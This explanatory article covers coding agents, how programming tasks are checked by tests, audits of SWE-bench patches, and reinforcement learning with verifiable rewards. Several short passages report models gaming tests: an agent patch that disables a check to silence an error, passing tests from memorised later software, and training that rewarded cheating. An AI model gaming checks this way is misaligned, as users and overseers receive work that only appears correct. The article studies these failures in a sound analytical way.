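# Coding agents as general agents: checkable code, code as an interface, and transfer to other work

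## What is a coding agent, and why might it count as a general agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop on a computer, reading and writing files, running programs and responding to the results until it has finished a task. The best-known examples are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Both companies built them for software developers, but within a year of Claude Code's release, people who had never programmed were using it to sort files and draft tax returns. Both companies now sell largely the same technology for general office work. A general agent is one that can do many kinds of computer work without anyone rebuilding it for each kind. Whether a coding agent already qualifies depends on what the coding contributes, and people who agree that it contributes a lot often disagree about what that contribution is.

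### The parts

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It handles text as tokens, units that are often part of a word. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's Codex agent, Michael Bolin (2026) describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. Any information the model needs about the state of a task has to be in the context window, so Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request.

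Text alone does nothing to a computer. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the tools, the instructions and the control loop. When the model needs something done, it produces a tool call, a structured request to run one predefined function with stated arguments, and the harness carries it out. (Usage varies a little. Nghi Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, keeps "harness" for what happens after the first prompt and calls the assembly beforehand "scaffolding". Most people use "harness" for both.)

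Bolin's sample list of tools includes a weather tool and a shell tool. The weather tool takes a latitude and a longitude and can only fetch a forecast. The shell is a text interface for running commands and programs, and its tool takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The shell tool's definition is about as short as the weather tool's, but it can start any program on the machine, including one that the model wrote a moment earlier.

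That is also why the shell needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which an agent can run code without affecting other systems. Codex's harness adds a description of the sandbox to the prompt, covering which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when it should ask for permission. Bolin points out that the sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own limits.

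### One loop, on a folder of receipts

Suppose someone has a folder of sixty receipts, some PDFs and some phone photos with names like IMG_4471.jpg. They ask an agent to rename each file by date, shop and amount, and to sort the files by month. The harness builds a prompt from its general instructions, the tool descriptions, the sandbox rules, the name of the current folder and, last, the request. The model returns a tool call for the shell command that lists a folder's contents. The harness runs the command, appends the sixty file names to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model.

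The file names don't help, so the model next calls a program that extracts text from the PDFs and returns the shops, dates and totals. For the photos, it runs a text-recognition program or, if it can, takes in the images directly. It then writes a short script that creates a folder for each month and moves every file to its new name. The script stops with an error halfway through because two coffees from the same café on the same day cost the same, so two files would end up with the same name. The error message goes into the prompt like any other output. The model changes the script to add a number to the second name, runs it on the remaining files, and lists the new folders to check whether there are still sixty receipts. It then writes a message to the user, and because that message contains no tool call, the loop ends.

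A coding agent reads, acts, observes and repeats, and nothing in this cycle is specific to programming. Bolin notes that a single request can take hundreds of tool calls. The prompt grows with each call, so the harness has to replace the older history with something shorter before the prompt fills the context window.

Not all mistakes produce an error message. If a receipt is dated 03/04, the agent may file it under March when it belongs in April, and the script will still run without errors.

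In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes trying Cowork, a version of Claude Code for non-programmers, on the day it came out. Willison asked it to go through a folder of blog drafts, leave out those already on his site and pick the ones closest to ready. The agent used a shell command to list text files changed in the last 90 days, found 46, ran 44 searches of the site and ranked the drafts. Willison thought the answer was good, but one of the top three drafts was a set of upgrade instructions that had already appeared in a software manual and had never been meant for the blog. The agent had searched only the blog, so it found no sign that the instructions had already been published.

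The loop doesn't explain why a model is good at choosing the next step. That ability comes partly from the model's initial training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, including programs, and partly from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and each one receives a score. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the choices made in high-scoring rollouts become more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right steps, but each rollout needs a score. When an automatic procedure supplies the score, that procedure is called a verifier, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes training the agent's first model this way on real coding tasks, and says the model can run tests repeatedly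 until they pass.

### Two senses of "subset"

Programming is one kind of computer work, alongside bookkeeping, booking travel and answering email. An agent that can only program therefore does only part of what a general agent does, and a high score on programming tasks is evidence about its ability in just one of many kinds of work.

However, most of the items on that long list fall within what an agent with a shell can at least attempt, because spreadsheets, calendars and invoices exist in software, and programs can operate software. The AI newsletter Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* makes this argument most directly: what matters is whether a task "can be done digitally", not whether it counts as coding. Its author, who has no coding experience, had Claude Code draft a tax filing from bank statements and invoices, reformat spreadsheets and choose a theatre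 date that suited both the calendar and the seat availability. For some time before Cowork, Willison had been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, provided the user knows how to handle it.

Both statements are true, and they don't conflict, because one is about the tasks people set and the other is about how the agent carries them out. But an agent that can attempt a task can't necessarily do it. A shell lets the agent open the bank statements, but whether the tax draft comes out right depends on the model's knowledge of tax and on whether the agent catches a missing invoice. Transformer reports that the draft was right throughout, which is encouraging, but this is one user checking one return.

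The phrase "anything software can reach" is also loose, because an agent's reach depends on its harness and permissions as much as on its model. The first Codex agent had no internet access, so it could write a program that queried a website, but the program would have got nothing back. In June 2025 OpenAI let users turn access on, which made a whole class of tasks possible. Other software has no API, the kind of interface through which one program sends requests to another. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) explains that the company gave Codex its own cursor so that it could look at the screen, click and type in such applications. Transformer's theatre booking likewise relied on an extension that let Claude Code control a web browser. These agents are therefore general partly because of code and partly because of other tools that their makers attached to the same loop.

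### From code completion to office work

The name Codex first referred to a model without an agent loop. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) describes the 2021 version as the model behind the original GitHub Copilot, which suggested code to programmers as they typed. OpenAI described it at the time as a system that translates natural language into code. Programmers had to run the code themselves to find out whether it worked.

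In 2024 researchers built agents that could edit a repository, the folder that holds a software project's files and their history. Bui names two early demonstrations, SWE-agent and OpenHands, which could take a bug report, find the relevant files, change them and run the project's tests. Bui credits Claude Code with leading the next move, from code-editor plug-ins to the terminal, the window where developers type shell commands.

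Anthropic introduced Claude Code as a limited research preview on February 24, 2025, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. It could search and edit code, write and run tests, and use command-line programs. Willison (2025) wrote about the release that day; a later *Fortune* article incorrectly dates it to February 2024. OpenAI released Codex CLI, which runs in the user's terminal, in April 2025, and the Codex agent, which works in a cloud sandbox, on May 16.

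Anthropic also offered other developers a kit for building on Claude Code's harness, the Claude Code SDK. It renamed the kit the Claude Agent SDK in September 2025; the accompanying article is dated September 29 in Anthropic's list of engineering posts. In the release announcement, Anthropic describes the kit as the same infrastructure that powers Claude Code and says it is useful for much besides coding. The migration guide shows how little had to change. In it, Anthropic tells most developers to install the package under its new name and update their references to it. One of the few substantive changes is that the kit no longer loads Claude Code's own standing instructions unless a developer asks for them, so a new agent starts with none by default. Anthropic therefore removed some programming-specific text and project settings from the defaults, but kept the loop, the tools and the model,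 with its training on code.

Cowork followed on January 12, 2026. Anthropic writes in *Cowork* (2026) that developers had used Claude Code for coding and then "for almost everything else", and that Cowork rests on "the very same foundations". The user picks a folder, and the agent can read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic's examples include sorting and renaming downloads, and making a spreadsheet of expenses from screenshots. Willison described Cowork as regular Claude Code in a less intimidating interface, with a sandbox already set up. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, that the team built Cowork in about a week and a half. That fits the idea that there was little to rebuild, but the short time also partly reflects how fast Claude Code writes software, since it did most of the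 building.

OpenAI did the same some months later. It extended Codex "beyond coding" on April 16, 2026, and on July 9 it announced ChatGPT Work, an office agent that uses Codex technology, in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). By then, according to OpenAI, non-developers were adopting Codex faster than developers were. The separate products have since begun to merge with the chatbots. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announces one such merger. In November 2026, OpenAI was planning to combine ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs and keep Codex as a separate entry point for programming, according to *OpenAI计划合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，Codex仍保持独立* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

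The history shows that two companies found a programming agent worth selling for other work with fairly few changes. It is much weaker evidence about how well the agents do that work, and weaker still about why they perform as they do.

### Three claims

The case for programming as the route to general agents contains three claims that are often presented as a single argument. Each could be true even if the other two were false.

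A computer can often check automatically whether a programming task has succeeded, which lets a model practise on a very large scale. Chess problems can also be checked this way, since a program can confirm a mate in three. But a model could train on millions of chess problems without gaining a way to rename a file or getting better at anything except chess. Training on code might have had similarly narrow results.

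**Useful interface.** Writing and running programs is a good way for a model to operate software. This can be true even if there is no verifier. A model that learned scripting only by reading programs written by people could still have sorted the receipts. It can also be true if the model's other abilities don't improve. The script may move all sixty files without error while the model remains as bad as ever at telling a business lunch from a private one.

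**Transfer.** Training on code makes a model better at other kinds of work. This could be true even of a chatbot without tools, if practice with programs made it more reliable at, for example, following nested conditions in a contract. The benefit might also come from predicting the next token of ordinary program text, without anyone checking whether the programs run.

If a coding agent sorts a folder of receipts well, that supports the claim that code is a useful interface for other work. It doesn't show that training on code transfers to other work, since the model may have learned all it knows about receipts from ordinary prose. To test the interface claim, researchers can give the same model the same tasks with and without the ability to run code. To test transfer, they can train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on code, and compare them on other work with the same tools.

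The companies' own explanations are mostly about code as an interface. When Anthropic released the Agent SDK, it wrote that "Code is everywhere", meaning that code runs every application and spreadsheet. In Nolan's account, the company planned to put strong coding first because it enables sophisticated tool use, and because technical customers could test the products before everyone else got them. These reasons to start with programming would hold even if learning to program never made a model better at anything else.

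## Why can a computer check the result of a programming task?

Code is easy to check mainly because a computer can run it. Someone picks an input whose correct output they already know, runs the program on it and compares the program's output with the correct one. The comparison takes milliseconds and requires no judgement, but it covers only what that person thought to check. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that even the field's standard tests pass many wrong programs and fail some correct ones.

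### What makes a task easy to check

Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking the finished grid, which takes about a minute. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap asymmetry of verification and notes that it can vanish or reverse. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

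Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and nearly all of those were easy to check. This is weaker support than it sounds because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. AI has therefore been tested on few hard-to-check benchmarks.

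Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of computing. Older software automated work that people could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping, while neural networks automate work whose results people can verify, because a model can practise such work. Karpathy's three conditions for practice overlap with Wei's five. The table applies all eight to a bug fix and a business strategy.

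| Condition | Fixing a bug that has tests | Writing a business strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is (Wei) | Mostly, once people accept the tests | Directors may disagree even after seeing the results |
| Fast to verify: within seconds (Wei) | Seconds, or minutes for a large project | Months or years |
| Scalable: many solutions at once (Wei) | Yes, in parallel sandboxes | A company follows one strategy at a time |
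| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely (Wei) | Fairly good, with the failures described below | Poor: a sound plan can fail in a recession |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank (Wei) | Partly | People can rank plans, but largely by how convincing they sound |
| Resettable: a new attempt can start afresh (Karpathy) | Yes, by restoring the files | No |
| Efficient: many attempts are possible (Karpathy) | Yes | No |
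| Rewardable: an automatic process scores each attempt (Karpathy) | Yes, a script runs the tests | Only with another model as the judge |

Of Wei's five conditions, programming does worst on continuous reward, because a test either passes or fails. Wei suggests averaging many pass-or-fail results into a graded score. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons meets all five conditions without such a fix. A program can measure every proposed answer, and smaller is always better.

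Much of the middle column depends on the task having tests. If the request is to make the code easier for the next programmer to read, most of the answers in that column get worse. But a strategy has parts that a program can check, such as whether the revenue forecast adds up. It makes more sense to ask which properties of a piece of work are checkable than to ask whether a whole profession is.

### From parsing to proof

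Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, the middle value once the list is in order. The agent writes this in Python:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The last line divides the length of the list by two, rounds down, and returns the item at that position. Python counts positions from zero, so for five numbers it returns the item at position 2, which is the third. The agent can get several kinds of feedback on these three lines, and each establishes something different.

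The check that takes the least computation is parsing, in which Python works out the grammatical structure of the text before running any of it. A missing bracket makes parsing fail, so none of the code runs. Successful parsing shows only that the text is syntactically valid Python.

A type check tests whether the parts of a program pass each other the right kinds of value. Many languages require this, but Python leaves it to separate tools, so `median("cab")` runs without error and returns the letter b. If the agent declares that the function takes a list of numbers, a type checker can find every place in a large project that passes it text instead, without running the project. It can't check whether the function returns the right number.

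Some faults appear only when the program runs. For example, `median([])` stops with an error because an empty list has no item at position 0. The error message includes the line that failed, so the agent knows that something is wrong for that input and where to look. A program that runs without errors may still return a wrong answer.

A test includes the expected answer, which all these lack. Suppose the agent writes three tests for its median function: the median of 3, 1, 2 should be 2; the median of the single number 7 should be 7; and the median of 5, 9, 1, 4, 8 should be 5. The function passes all three but returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. By the usual convention, the answer is 2.5, halfway between the two middle values. The function is wrong for nearly every list of even length, but the tests only used lists of odd length.

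Performance measurements record how long a program takes or how much memory it uses. Unlike tests, they give a graded score, so an agent can try one version after another and keep the fastest. But each measurement applies to one machine and one set of inputs, and other programs running on the machine add noise. The measurements also don't show whether the program is correct, since a wrong program can be very fast.

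Formal proof is the most thorough check. Someone writes a specification in a logical language, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it for every permitted input, not just the tested ones. Few programmers do this, because it is laborious. In *Prediction*, Willison (2025) reports the programmer Martin Kleppmann's argument that AI will make it mainstream, because AI-written code needs stronger checks and language models make the difficult proof tools easier to use.

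Even a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may not match what the user wants. One accepted definition of the median requires at least half the numbers to be no larger than it and at least half to be no smaller. For 1, 2, 3, 4, the agent's function returns 3, which meets this definition because three of the numbers are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller. The function meets the definition for every non-empty list, so a proof checker could certify it, even though the user wanted 2.5 for this list.

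### Checking a repair: SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did more than any other benchmark to bring automatic checks to real software projects. To build it, the researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that the projects' maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that also changed the project's tests.

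Next they ran those tests on the code before and after the human repair, and kept only the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. In each task, a model gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and has to produce a patch (a set of edits).

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the programmer who fixed it added a test to check that the function returns that expression correctly. This is a fail-to-pass test, meaning that it fails on the old code and must pass after a correct patch. Passing it shows that the reported fault is gone, at least for that expression.

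A patch could remove the crash but break something else, so each task also has pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the repair and must still pass afterwards. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 such tests per task. A patch counts as resolving the issue only if every test of both kinds passes.

In SWE-bench, only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single such test has to cover everything the user asked for. This weakness hardly mattered in 2023, when the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but it matters more with models that resolve most of them.

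### Checking what is left on the machine: Terminal-Bench

Many tasks on a computer don't end in a patch, so Terminal-Bench checks the state in which the agent leaves the machine. Its simplest task, which *Terminal-Bench Task Design* reproduces, is to create a file called hello.txt containing the words "Hello, world!". The test checks for the file and its contents, regardless of which commands the agent used.

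*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the same four parts for harder tasks: an instruction, a sealed software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The reference solution is there to show that the task is possible and that the tests accept at least one way of doing it. Terminal-Bench's guide, *Tasks*, tells contributors to keep the tests out of the environment, and the harness copies them in only after the agent has run. In one task the guide mentions, the agent has to set up a storage bucket, a container for files on a cloud service, and the test checks that the right bucket exists.

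Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, in fields from security to data science, and an agent passes a task only if all of that task's tests succeed. However, Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which rebuilds the benchmark for another testing framework, reports that scoring sometimes failed because the test scripts download software and the network dropped out. It therefore allows up to three scoring attempts.

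A final-state check would also work on the folder of receipts. A short script could confirm that sixty files remain and that each is in the folder for the month in its name. The script would need a list of the true dates to catch the receipt dated 03/04 that the agent filed under March. A final-state check also misses damage done along the way, such as the agent deleting an unrelated file, unless a test covers it.

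### How much a pass shows

Researchers on automatic program repair call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct if it meets the requirement. A plausible patch can be wrong, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem back more than a decade, to systems that predate language models. In one early study of such systems, plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

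A little probability shows why tests let errors through. Suppose a faulty program gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random from those the program will meet in use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs and the tester runs 100 tests, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bringing it below 5% takes 299 tests. The odds get worse if an agent writes many candidates and keeps whichever one passes. With ten such programs whose faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets through 100 tests is about 99%. (Training a model against weak tests raises the further problem that it can learn to exploit them.)

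Real tests are seldom random, which can make them better or worse at finding faults. If odd and even lengths are equally common, the median function is wrong on nearly half of all lists, and ten random tests would almost certainly expose the fault. The three tests above missed it because their writer considered only odd lengths, and a hundred more like them would have missed it too. One list of four different numbers would have exposed it. Random testing also requires someone or something to supply the right answer for every input, which testers call the oracle problem.

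### What audits of the tests found

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmer changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

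They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the human one. The tests found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Extrapolating, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect, and that the various weaknesses inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

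In one of their cases, SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates in a certain mode. The human programmer corrected the check. The agent's patch turned the check off in that mode, which removed the false error but also let actual imaginary coordinates through.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a higher figure by strengthening the tests. They added tests for code near each repair that the existing tests didn't cover. They also had a model write plausible but incorrect patches, then wrote tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, the code gives a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so it didn't catch 25 patches that would fail on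 a password stored as a number.

The two studies looked at different agents with different methods, so the rise from 11% to 20% doesn't show that newer agents write worse patches. The higher figure may also count some correct patches as wrong. Wu and colleagues warn that added tests can reject valid alternatives, because the human repair they rely on contains choices that nobody required. Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen such tests, but it too relied on a language model's judgement.

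Tests that are too strict were already a problem in 2023. For the 2024 screening, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and discarded 68.3% of the tasks. One rejected task required the agent to produce a warning message word for word, though the wording came from a discussion the agent couldn't see.

The screening missed some flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 surviving tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that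 appears nowhere in the task, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

A model can also pass a task's tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

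That recommendation didn't last either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200, and a separate team of engineers found 249. Most of the flaws were again hidden or overly strict requirements, but the engineers marked tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong user's separate audit of the full set, counted 15–24% of the cases as unsolvable. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so they must be passing some that OpenAI labels broken.

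### Would a maintainer accept it?

Tests check behaviour, and a project's maintainers care about more than that. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

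Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the automatic ones. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

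Maintainers rejected some of the patches for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests barely check. They rejected others after finding that the patch didn't solve the problem or that it broke other code, which the tests had missed.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise after feedback, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may well be different for current models.

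METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one. OpenAI's figure was much higher, at 59.4%, but OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be most common, and a patch that fails a flawed test can still be wrong. METR's sample is also too small to give a precise rate.

### Is checking easier than solving?

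The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that checking is easier than solving outside the cases people select to show it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the intuition to computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. But those problems belong to a class called NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief applies only to problems already selected for easy checking.

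Wentworth's counterexample comes from programming. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies in the comments that the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it comes from daily life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and a person can tell that an application is useful without being able to build it. He adds that a customer doesn't have to evaluate every program they receive. If nobody can tell whether a program will stop running, the customer can reject it and ask for one that obviously will.

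Wentworth answers that reviewing is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. It becomes hard when a claim covers all possible inputs, or when somebody is trying to hide a fault from the reviewer. Both happen in security. Christiano grants that security holes are hard to find, but argues that once someone has found one, others can confirm it quickly, if necessary by carrying out the attack. People could therefore use AI systems to look for holes, and would only have to check the ones the systems report.

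The audits give each of them some support. Thousands of wrong patches passed tests that the field had relied on for years, as one would expect from Wentworth's argument. But once Yu and colleagues thought of a password stored as a number, a single test exposed 25 faulty patches. One failing input proves a program wrong, but tests can prove that it has no faults only if the possible inputs are few enough to try them all.

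How hard it is to check a result also depends on what people have prepared. Wei describes this as front-loading, since anyone with an answer key can mark a competition maths problem, and anyone with good test cases can check a program without reading it. The preparation can take a lot of work, as OpenAI's panels of engineers suggest, but people do it once and can then use it to check any number of attempts. Preparation wouldn't help much with the business strategy, because nobody can write the answer key in advance.

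An agent working for a user often has no ready-made tests for the program it writes. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls such tests privileged information, because a model may have them for its training problems but later have to infer its own from the wording of a request. Inferred tests are still useful for catching slips. But if the agent takes "median" to mean the item halfway along the sorted list, it will probably write 3 as the expected answer for 1, 2, 3, 4, and its function will pass even though the correct median is 2.5.

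## How are checkable programming tasks used to train a model?

Tests that a programmer wrote to confirm one fix can also grade thousands of a model's attempts at it. AI companies use such tests both to compare models and to train them. The training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), reinforces whatever passes the tests, which has included a good deal of cheating.

### One task, eight attempts

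Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a small example of the whole procedure in *MCP-Universe RL*. They used gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model from OpenAI, and their tasks were real bug reports. For each report, the model got a shell and a copy of the project from before the bug was fixed.

The model attempted each task eight times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the attempts soon diverge. One might search for the error message while another runs the existing tests first. Each rollout needs its own sandbox because the agent changes files and the score depends on their final state. At the end of each rollout, a program ran hidden tests in that sandbox and gave a reward of 1 if they passed and 0 if they didn't.

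Suppose two of the eight attempts pass, so that the average reward is 0.25. The training program next works out each rollout's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it did than the other attempts at the same task. A common formula is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

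Comparing attempts within a group corrects for difficulty. If seven of the eight pass, each pass gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If only one passes, it gets +2.65. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a simpler formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its paper on that model. It subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to lopsided groups, such as those with a single success.

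Last comes the update. The training program adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those in rollouts with negative advantages become less likely. It ignores the text that the shell returned, since the model didn't choose it. It also limits how far one update can go, because eight attempts are thin evidence. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, apply the limit to the ratio

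s = (new probability / old probability)^(1/n),

which compares how likely the model is to produce the whole rollout after and before the change, where n is the rollout's length in tokens. Once s has moved past a set bound in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no more gain. The root is there because small changes multiply. Making every token 0.01% more likely makes a rollout of 30,000 tokens about twenty times as likely.

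Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent reads an irrelevant file on its way to a correct repair, training also makes reading that file a little more likely. Training separates useful steps from irrelevant ones only over many groups, because useful steps appear more often in the attempts that pass.

In Luo and colleagues' run, the success rate rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43 over 60 training steps. The average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens as the model learned to investigate for longer before editing. The success rates were measured on the training tasks, so they show that the procedure works but not how well the model would do on unfamiliar software.

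### From GitHub to a training task

DeepSeek built 24,667 tasks to train coding agents, more than ten times as many as SWE-bench has. Both sets of tasks come from issues and pull requests on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code.

DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of an issue and the pull request that resolved it, then filtered them using fixed rules and a language model's judgement. Each usable pair needed a reasonable description of the problem, the human-written fix and tests for that fix. Getting old software to run takes a lot of work, since a project may depend on particular versions of many other packages. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 itself installed the packages, resolved conflicts between them and ran the tests.

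DeepSeek then kept an environment only if the human repair made at least one failing test pass and made no passing test fail. This left tens of thousands of environments in languages including Python, Java, C++ and PHP.

The acceptance rule shows that the software runs and that the tests distinguish the human repair from the original code, but not that the tests would reject a wrong repair. The audits of SWE-bench found many wrong repairs that passed. In training, a wrong repair that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one.

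Less than a third of the roughly 85,000 tasks in DeepSeek's training set were coding tasks. The largest group, 50,275 tasks, were questions the agent had to answer by searching the web. Another 5,908 were problems in mathematics, logic and data science that required running code.

### A verifier for a holiday

The remaining 4,417 tasks were more like everyday errands, such as planning a trip. DeepSeek made them checkable by having an agent build each one as a small piece of software. The agent started in a sandbox with a shell and a search tool. It collected data, for example on hotels and restaurants, stored it in a database, and wrote tools for querying it, such as one that lists every hotel in a city.

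Next the agent writes a simple task and two Python functions. One function solves the task, and the other, the verifier, checks a proposed answer. The solving function may use only the tools and ordinary logic. It can't read the database directly, so a model that has only the tools can in principle solve the task too. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises one of the functions. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the task harder and updates both functions, adding tools if needed.

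In DeepSeek's example, a traveller wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, without visiting any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant twice. On the second day, if the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must have at least 4.0 stars, and the afternoon's attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels.

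Finding a plan that meets all these requirements means searching very many combinations, but checking one plan takes only a few comparisons. Suppose a model proposes an 820-yuan hotel, a 140-yuan lunch and a 190-yuan dinner. The meals total 330 yuan, which is acceptable, but if the dinner restaurant has 3.9 stars, the plan fails.

The check works because everything the traveller asked for can be looked up in the database. It can't show whether the trip would be pleasant or whether the restaurant has since closed. Having one agent write both functions is also risky. If it misreads "under 350 yuan" as a limit on each meal, both functions will contain the same mistake and their results will still agree.

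The tasks were hard for models at the time. On a random sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%, and the best model from a competitor solved 62%.

Luo and colleagues used a similar check for errands such as placing an order or moving money between accounts. Their evaluator queried the application's database to see whether the agent had completed the task. The success rate rose from about 0.48 to 0.55. In a separate run on web research, a language model compared the agent's answer with a reference answer, and the rate rose from about 0.22 to 0.52. They used the same training software as for the bug reports and changed only the task specifications, which name the tools and the verifier.

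Code can help train a general agent even if programming skill doesn't transfer at all, because developers, and increasingly agents, can use it to build practice versions of other work that include a verifier.

### When every attempt fails

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose each attempt at a task passes with probability q, independently of the others. With eight attempts, the chance that they all pass or all fail is

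q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts in a group pass or all fail, which leaves the group without a training signal, is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance is 66% at a pass rate of 5% and 92% at 1%. With pass/fail rewards, most of the computing used on the hardest tasks is therefore wasted, and the amount can be large because a rollout can take hundreds of tool calls. Very easy tasks have the same problem, since a pass rate of 90% also leaves 43% of groups without a signal.

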